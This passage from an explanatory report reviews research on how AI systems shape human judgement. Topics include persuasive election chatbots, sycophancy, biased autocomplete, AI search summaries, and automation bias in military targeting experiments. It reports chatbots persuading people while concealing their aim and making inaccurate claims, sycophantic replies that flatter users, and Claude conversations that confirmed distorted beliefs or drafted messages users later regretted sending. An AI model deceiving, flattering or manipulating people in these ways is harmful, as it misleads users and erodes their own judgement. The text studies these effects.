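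The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, and chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

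The chatbots relied mainly on politeness and evidence, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

In the United States, the conversations seldom shifted opinions enough to change how someone planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who did not co-write the study, told Science News that the conversations changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they saw their own. Similar shifts could matter more among undecided people.

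### What people know about their persuader

In one experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI did not reduce how far it shifted people's opinions, but also showing them its instructions cut the shift by about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested 1,500 British adults in July 2026 with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. People who saw no label moved by 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent AI label moved by 13.1. A third group, who saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, moved by 6.3 points.

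The plain label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, with or without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. But explaining the system's purpose does not always work as well. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that about 61 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. When participants saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5 per cent still did, a difference that could have been due to chance. Shoppers may expect a seller to push its own goods, or a general warning may be less effective than seeing the chatbot's actual instructions.

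The shopping result supports the earlier suspicion that AI can influence people even when they know its purpose. The political chatbot was clearly more persuasive when its purpose was hidden, but people who had read its instructions still changed their opinions half as much as those who hadn't. Some of them may simply have thought its arguments were good.

### Agreement instead of argument

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, makes people surer of the position they already hold. It differs from persuasion, in which a chatbot moves people towards a position someone else has chosen.

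*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how sycophantic replies affect people in conflict with someone else. The replies raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 1.08 points on the study's scale and lowered their stated likelihood of trying to repair the conflict by 0.53 points. Participants also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again (by 0.51 points). The increase in feeling right was larger among participants who already viewed AI favourably. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore gain more loyal customers while making them less willing to repair their conflicts with other people.

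Agreement can also mislead people about questions that have a correct answer. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's help, and the researchers measured their confidence separately from their success. If the rule is "any three rising numbers" and a user guesses "even numbers rising by two", a sycophantic chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both examples fit her guess, so she becomes more confident, but neither could show her that it is too narrow. An example like 3, 7, 50 would be more informative because it follows the rule but doesn't fit her guess.

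If the commander who suspects the truck asks a sycophantic system whether her suspicion is reasonable, she may get her own view back with extra reasons and mistake it for a second opinion. The system would not have pushed her towards a new view, but she would be less likely to notice that the truck is carrying bread.

### Whether persuaded people have used their own judgement

Some researchers welcome signs that facts persuade people. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Ethan Porter of George Washington University said that people evidently do not reject facts just because they conflict with prior beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies found it encouraging that evidence persuades people better than appeals to emotion or group loyalty.

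Suppose a woman opposes a charge for driving into her city because she thinks it would not make the buses faster. A chatbot gives her correct figures from three cities where such a charge did make them faster, and she changes her mind. She has responded to a good reason, and it would be odd to call her less autonomous than a neighbour who refused to look at the figures.

Now suppose the chatbot invented two of the three cities. She reads the same words, thinks just as carefully and reaches the same opinion. But, like the tennis viewer, she would have reached it whatever the facts were. Her opinion depends on what the chatbot's operator wanted her to believe. Roskies herself warned that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are accurate.

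A defender of these systems could answer that human persuaders were also more persuasive the more claims they made. They could add that deferring to a reliable adviser can be reasonable, so believing a chatbot whose claims are mostly true may be too.

But an overall accuracy figure can mislead here, as it did for the software that flagged trucks. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that did most to make models persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so people who relied on the overall figure of 81 per cent would put too much trust in the chatbots most likely to change their minds. The pace also makes claims harder to check, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is more than one every 25 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back.

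Rand points out, in Waldron's account, that even an argument built on accurate claims can mislead through what it omits. A chatbot could make a truthful case for either side of the driving charge. If the woman hears only one side, whoever chose the chatbot's instructions has largely chosen her opinion, even though she reasoned well about everything she heard.

Believing in the invented cities does not make her foolish, and most people would hesitate to blame her for it. She did use her judgement, but it could not protect her, or anybody affected by her decision, from an error in the information she had.

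### From paid volunteers to ordinary life

Participants in all the experiments on political opinions were paid, or at least recruited for a survey, and those in the British studies had to complete a minimum number of exchanges. A campaign has to get people's attention itself before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore treats getting voters to engage as a separate step from getting them to accept a message.

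In one field experiment, chatbots did much worse than the laboratory results might suggest. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited people who had posted insults, threats or similar comments on Reddit to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour. About 12 per cent responded. Some of the conversations were thoughtful, and 21 per cent of participants showed some self-reflection. But among the 893 people in the experiment, those who talked with a chatbot did not behave significantly better over the following month than a control group. The researchers recruited them in 2023 and 2024, so a current model might do better. A habit of insulting strangers may also be harder to change than an opinion about policy.

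Other experiments did find changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by more than ten percentage points. But the models and strategies that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. People's sense of having learned something was associated with a change in attitude but not with signing. A study that measures only opinions could therefore misidentify which system is most likely to change what people do.

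A signature or part of a £1 bonus is also a small thing to give away. None of these experiments tested a doctor, judge or officer making a decision in their own field that could seriously harm someone else. Such a person might argue back harder than a survey volunteer, or might have far less than 14 minutes to do so.

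## Influence through drafts, rankings and habits that users do not notice

Software can change what people think without arguing with them. It can finish their sentences, rank some search results above others, or show them its answers to questions they are also answering until they begin to answer as it does. People have less reason to be on guard than in a debate, because nothing on the screen looks like an attempt to change their minds.

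### Drafts that lean one way

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. When they paused, the assistant suggested a continuation of their sentence, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue for social media in one group and against it in another.

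People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the position it favoured. In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

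The assistant's influence probably did not come only from paid volunteers accepting suggestions to finish early. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. The fastest writers leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, but even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned its way.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced or that it had influenced them. Of those who probably already agreed with it, 10 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those it contradicted. In the second group, only about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

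The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. In a later experiment, Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers avoided this problem by asking for opinions weeks in advance. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,097 people then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

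The same team also had 1,485 people write about standardised tests in education. Biased suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Opinions shifted less in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, so the arguments seem to have had more effect when they appeared while people were mid-sentence.

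Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not establish why people's attitudes shifted. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or work out what they think by looking at it. The assistant's points may also come to mind more easily afterwards, which would help to explain the shift among people who rejected every suggestion. The experiments did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

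The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Such a notice is much vaguer than the full instructions that halved a political chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Science News also reports that about three-quarters of users consider the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", which may make a warning hard to apply. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the suggestions while people were writing.

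### What comes first and what never appears

Suppose software ranks 200 job applications and a manager has time to read only the top 20. She can judge those 20 carefully, and even reject them all, but she cannot choose the person ranked 21st because she never reads that application. The ranking alone has ruled out 180 applicants, and reading the top 20, however carefully, will not show her whether it was fair to the rest.

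Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that the order of search results could change how people intended to vote. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result as a shift of up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups, without people's knowledge. In the 2022 experiments, on answer boxes and voice assistants, Americans were asked about two candidates for prime minister of Australia so that everyone would start undecided. Voters who have followed a campaign for months would presumably be harder to move.

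Many search pages now open with an AI-written summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes towards their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a small effect. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle.

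The effect on what people planned to do was less consistent. Summaries that stressed harms also changed people's intentions and their support for related policies, but the changes from summaries that stressed benefits were small enough to be due to chance. Favourable summaries had more effect on people who trusted AI more and on those who knew little about the issue, who are also the least able to tell what a summary has left out.

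AI summaries usually cite sources, but hardly anyone checks them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1 per cent of visits. When a summary appeared, they also clicked less overall and more often ended their browsing session. The summaries may not have caused this, because they may appear more often for questions that need only a short answer. Still, someone who stops at the summary could not tell that it had left out a study, even if they might spot a claim that looks wrong.

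### Errors that outlast the system

The effects of a biased system can persist after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave volunteers a made-up medical task. Each image showed a tissue sample of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the volunteers had to say whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For half of them, more dark cells meant a positive result, and for the rest, more light cells did. Anyone could apply the rule by looking.

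In one experiment, 100 people saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, above each of 60 samples of dark and light cells. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of 40 per cent one colour and 60 per cent the other. People with the labels misjudged 35 per cent of these ten samples, while a group without labels misjudged 6 per cent. Both groups then judged 25 more samples without labels. The people who had seen labels earlier still misjudged 18 per cent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5 per cent in the other group. They also tended to make the same mistake on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a mix they had not seen before.

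Unlike in the writing experiments, many people noticed something wrong. In the experiment just described, 58 per cent of those who had used the system said they had detected errors in its advice. In a further experiment, 80.7 per cent said so, yet people who began with the system's help made its characteristic errors almost as often after it was switched off (33 per cent) as before (37 per cent). People can know that a system is sometimes wrong without knowing which of their own habits came from it.

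In the same experiment, doing the task well alone first did not protect people from the system's influence. Some people judged 40 samples before the system was available and misjudged only 7 per cent of the 40/60 samples. When the labels appeared, their error rate on these samples rose to 37 per cent.

Vicente and Matute call the influence long-term, which goes beyond their evidence, because participants worked with and without assistance in the same experiment. They also acknowledge that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The volunteers were students and online participants, so an experienced pathologist might recover faster or might never have followed the labels.

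In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and back to other people.

1. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
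2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new sets, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and showed almost no bias overall, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time.
4. These people then judged 300 more sets. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.
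5. The researchers looked at the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same set. In the first block of trials, 51 per cent of these were "more sad". By the last block it was 61 per cent.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. A system trained to predict inconsistent answers can improve its score by using any pattern it finds, including a slight tendency to say "sad". When the researchers trained the network on random answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it called every set sad, but its bias stayed at 3 points when they trained it on correct answers with the same tilt.

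Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. These people did not exaggerate the bias, and those who then saw their answers did not become more biased. Part of the difference came from what people believed about their partner, since the bias grew less when the researchers told them that the network's answers came from a human.

The experiment completed only one turn of the loop. The bias would keep growing only if someone trained a new system on the judgements of people the first system had influenced, and nobody corrected those judgements.

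A separate task tested whether 120 people noticed how algorithms influenced their judgement. They estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. By the study's measure, the biased algorithm distorted people's estimates as much as the accurate one improved them, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. They may have been more willing to admit learning from an accurate algorithm, or may have assumed that whatever they had learned was right.

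### Handing over judgement in ordinary conversations

Laboratory tasks cannot show how often people give up their own judgement in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered in a situation when her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him, or call someone's partner "toxic". In some conversations, the chatbot wrote romantic messages for the user to send, with instructions on how many hours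 to wait.

The researchers kept the conversations private by having AI models read them. A small version of Claude removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and the models summarised groups of similar conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

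The models detected evidence of actual harm in fewer cases. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and most of them went on believing it. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that the chatbot had drafted. Some later wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had read and sent the message themselves, but recognised only afterwards that it did not sound like them.

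User ratings would not have exposed the problem. People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave well below average ratings when they had apparently acted, or made value judgements, against their own values. Those conversations often contained signs of regret.

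The exact rates deserve some caution. Over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that even a few false alarms would inflate the rates. If the procedure wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, such mistakes would account for 50 of the 76 cases reported in every 100,000 conversations.

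Other errors would make the rates too low. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The contrast between relationships and software is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the figure of one in 1,300 could be far from the true rate.

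They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This comparison used only conversations that users had chosen to rate, so the increase may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with a chatbot.

### Why approving the result is a weak safeguard

Suppose a bank has its loan officer write a short note on each applicant before she decides. For one applicant, she types "His income" and the software suggests "has been irregular over the past two years". She deletes this and writes "comes mostly from summer work", which is fairer. But she is now thinking about gaps in his pay rather than the fifteen years in which he never missed the rent. When she rereads the note, she agrees with all of it, and she refuses the loan.

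Her approval is sincere, and she does catch some errors. She might well have corrected a wrong salary, for example. But she checks the note against her own opinion of the applicant, which the software helped to form. She had no earlier verdict for the software to change, so she does not feel that she deferred to it, and she could honestly tell the bank that it had not changed her mind.

A writer who receives an explicit recommendation at least knows what she is agreeing or disagreeing with. A suggestion that appears in the middle of her own sentence is harder to separate from her thinking.

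One remedy is to form a view before seeing the machine's. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This probably helps with a single essay. It may be less helpful to someone who uses the same system every day, since in the face experiment people's first answers became more biased even though they gave them before seeing the machine's.

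Human approval protects even less against omissions. A reviewer can strike out items she sees on a list, but that doesn't restore what the software left out. The same is true of ranked lists of military targets.

### Editors, staff and search engines

People have long relied on others to prepare their decisions. Newspaper editors choose what goes on the front page, aides draft ministers' letters, and search engines ranked pages long before they added AI summaries. Most people would still say that the minister's letter is hers. Influence before a decision is not enough to make the decision someone else's, because almost all decisions are influenced in this way.

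This is a good reply to anyone who objects to drafts or rankings in themselves. It is less reassuring about scale. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and no human aide drafts for that many people. Uniformity probably matters more than scale. Suppose a thousand loan officers each have a human assistant. Some will be hard on seasonal workers and others generous, so their leanings partly cancel out, and an applicant refused by one bank can try another. If all thousand officers use the same model, the applicant may meet the same unhelpful phrase at every bank.

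Uniformity has advantages too. When Glickman and Sharot's participants worked with the accurate algorithm, their own estimates became more accurate. A company can also correct a fault in a widely used model for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a thousand assistants. But it has to find the fault first, and if everyone makes the same mistake, there may be no different answer to draw attention to it.

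Search engines and news agencies already had much of this reach and uniformity, so AI differs from them in degree. The experiments may also overstate the influence of everyday software, because the researchers deliberately biased their assistants. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary assistant would probably lean less, and in different directions on different subjects.

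A language model's leanings could be harder to allow for than those of a newspaper or an adviser. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, and a minister learns over the years that her aide is too kind to farmers. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may favour an opinion by accident, without even its developers knowing. A user who did work out the model's leanings might have to start again after the next update.

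## Accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation

A recommendation is easier to resist than a half-finished sentence or a ranked list, because people can see that it is advice. They can still make the mistake of following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Researchers have measured both mistakes by giving people a task and advice that is sometimes wrong.

### How a more accurate machine can lead to more mistakes

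Suppose software watches a road for the commander and marks suspicious trucks. It marks a bakery truck, and she approves a strike although the drone video shows the loaves. This is an error of commission, because she acted on wrong output. Later the software leaves a truck unmarked, and she lets it pass although the video shows a rocket launcher on the back. This is an error of omission, because she took the missing mark to mean that the truck was harmless, when it meant only that the software had not marked it. Both errors are forms of automation bias, but omissions are harder to find afterwards because nobody signs a form when they ignore a truck.

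More reliable software can make automation-bias errors more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people check a machine less when they rarely find mistakes.

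Suppose the software misjudges ten trucks in every hundred. The officer has often seen it fail, so she checks carefully and catches nine of the ten mistakes. A new version misjudges only three trucks in every hundred, but she has stopped checking. Three mistakes now get through instead of one, so the decisions are worse even though the software has improved.

This doesn't always happen. If the new version misjudged one truck in a thousand, the decisions would be better than before even with no checking. But the officer's approval would then add nothing to the safety the software provides.

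### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public's answers came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn had designed the task for that experiment and given it to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

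Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to her own country's forces or to an enemy. She judged it by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. An adviser gave an identification. The researchers told her whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, and whether it had gone through extensive testing or was still being tested.
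3. She saw a reminder of her own answer and either confirmed or changed it.

Participants first practised on five aircraft and learnt each time whether they were right. They then judged ten more, five easier and five harder. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be correct, so it was wrong about half the time. In a few trials, participants received no advice. Some of the harder pictures hid one of the three features completely, so the researchers counted errors only in the easier trials, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

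In the easier trials with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time (143 of 1,592 trials), compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets (20 of 516).

Kahn and colleagues also give a higher pair of figures, 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. This is consistent with the lower pair because the lower pair covers all 1,592 trials, including the roughly half in which the AI's advice was correct and there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair comes from a statistical model of the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rate. The higher pair is therefore the better measure of how often a wrong recommendation led to a wrong decision.

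Even the higher pair of figures probably understates how easily people gave way, because it includes participants who had already misidentified the aircraft and so could not switch to the wrong answer. In the practice round, the public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77 per cent. If both groups were about as accurate in the easier trials, the public abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about one in nine.

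### What the figure for rejected advice means

The study also reports that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

The figure probably reflects much less distrust than it seems to, because the researchers counted a participant as following advice only if she changed her answer. If a cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly, the AI also called it friendly, and she kept her answer, this rule would count her as not following the advice, even though she agreed with it.

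The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the advice was correct in about half of the trials, 45 per cent of all trials is about nine in ten of those with correct advice. Cadets who could identify three aircraft in four on their own would not have disagreed with the AI nearly so often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they include only cases where a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one.

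### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

However, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice in a statistical model that controlled for the other differences. In the original nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A model that tests for a steady rise or fall could miss this pattern.

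The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Of the 529 cadets invited by email, 236 took part, in return for a very small amount of course credit.

Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as well calibrated, partly because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system outside an experiment, but in this one the advice was just as likely to be wrong however the adviser's testing was described. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check, much as an officer might respond to a manufacturer's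 claims.

### Answering before the machine does

The experiment tested only errors of commission, since participants had no chance to miss something that the AI had failed to flag. A more serious limit is that everyone answered before seeing the advice, so participants could make the error only by abandoning a judgement they had just stated.

An officer who receives a nomination is looking at the truck because the software picked it out, and she has usually formed no judgement of her own about it. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with tissue samples, the machine's label appeared above the picture from the start, and people who saw the labels misjudged the misleading samples far more often than people who saw none. The task and participants differed from those in the cadets' experiment, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the gap in results comes from seeing the machine's answer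 first. The tissue result is still a good reason not to treat the cadets' 8.3 per cent as an estimate for systems that give their answer first. The cadets answered before they saw the machine's recommendation, a safeguard that researchers propose against automation bias and that fielded systems often lack.

### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed.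 The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 61.9 per cent of the time their decision about the missile was the opposite of what their first identification implied. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer.

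People were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. The published percentages imply that when the machine disagreed with them, they abandoned roughly 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones, even though its advice contained no information. They were also more reluctant to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests some hesitation about killing.

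People were easier to sway when they were uncertain. Those who reversed their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 among those who kept theirs. They were no more confident after switching, so many apparently followed the robot while still doubting it. People who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more, which suggests that they gave way because they thought it competent and not merely to be agreeable.

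When the robot agreed, people became about 16 per cent more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An approver whose software agrees with her may likewise feel that she has had a second opinion, even when the agreement is only a coincidence.

Deferring to the robot would have been reasonable if these participants had reason to think it more reliable than themselves, but nobody had shown them that it was reliable. They also couldn't learn this as they went along, because the researchers never told them whether they had been right.

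In the second experiment, the researchers varied how human the robot looked and behaved. People trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, whichever version it was. The task shows how people treat advice when the stakes seem grave and they cannot check the answer. Holbrook and colleagues say that it was not a model of how armed forces identify targets.

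### Advice on a moral question

A machine can also advise people on what ought to matter. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which had the fewest deaths, about four million.

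After the cadets chose, their adviser recommended keeping the total number of deaths as low as possible. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Cadets changed their decisions about as often after advice from the robot (49 per cent) as after advice from the human (48 per cent), even though several said they distrusted the robot's morals. One wrote that the robot was a computer program and "does not know moral correctness". Very few said they had just done as the adviser told them. Those who changed their decision to reduce deaths mostly explained that fewer deaths were better, and those who refused to change said that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not.

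None of this is automation bias in the strict sense, because the question has no agreed answer to measure the advice against. A cadet who had not thought about the total number of deaths, and changed her mind when the adviser mentioned it, may have been responding to a good reason. That explanation is harder to apply to a cadet who moved one way and then, minutes later, the other, without learning any new fact about the war. For many of these cadets, which consideration counted most seems to have depended on the most recent recommendation.

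Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had another chance to think. The advice to protect civilians also always came last, which makes it unclear how far it persuaded cadets and how far they were already returning to their own view.

### Wrong answers that people could have checked

People also adopt wrong answers when they could work out the right one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, using questions adapted from a test of whether people think past their first impression. In a question of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p. The tempting answer is 20p, but then the notebook alone would cost £2.20.

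Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI chatbot before answering and did in more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone, and when it was wrong they scored 15 points lower. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

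According to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent. Scores fell by much less than 73 points because many people would have got these questions wrong without the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator. Someone who uses a calculator hands over one step but still decides what to do with the result, whereas someone who surrenders adopts the machine's judgement as her own. The experiments measured people's answers and confidence, not their reasoning, so the results cannot always distinguish surrender from a quick and reasonable bet that the chatbot would be right. The chatbot often was right, and when it was, people who relied on it did much better than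 those who worked alone.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change the result by putting people under time pressure. In the third, they paid for correct answers and told participants after each question whether they had been right. These changes affected overall scores, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered them. People who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less, were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers.

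Advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and participants earn money for accuracy. For the commander, admitting "I don't know what is in that truck" may matter most, because it is a reason not to fire.

### Why the results differ

Each study counted something different, so the rates in the table below are not strictly comparable, but the differences in study design help explain why the rates differ.

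| Study | When people saw the advice | Whether they could check it | How often they went along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | After their own answer | Yes, against the picture | 8.3% of trials with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | After their own answer | Yes, against the picture | 18.2% of trials with wrong advice |
| Tossell and colleagues | After their own answer | No agreed right answer | 48% of cadets, after the first advice |
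| Holbrook and colleagues | After their own answer | Only from memory | 58.3% of random disagreements |
| Shaw and Nave | Before answering, if they asked | Yes, by working it out | 73.2% of faulty answers |

Uncertainty explains much of the difference between the results of the aircraft and drone experiments. The cadets had the three features in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had glimpsed among seven others. The drone results support this explanation, since the least confident participants deferred to the machine most.

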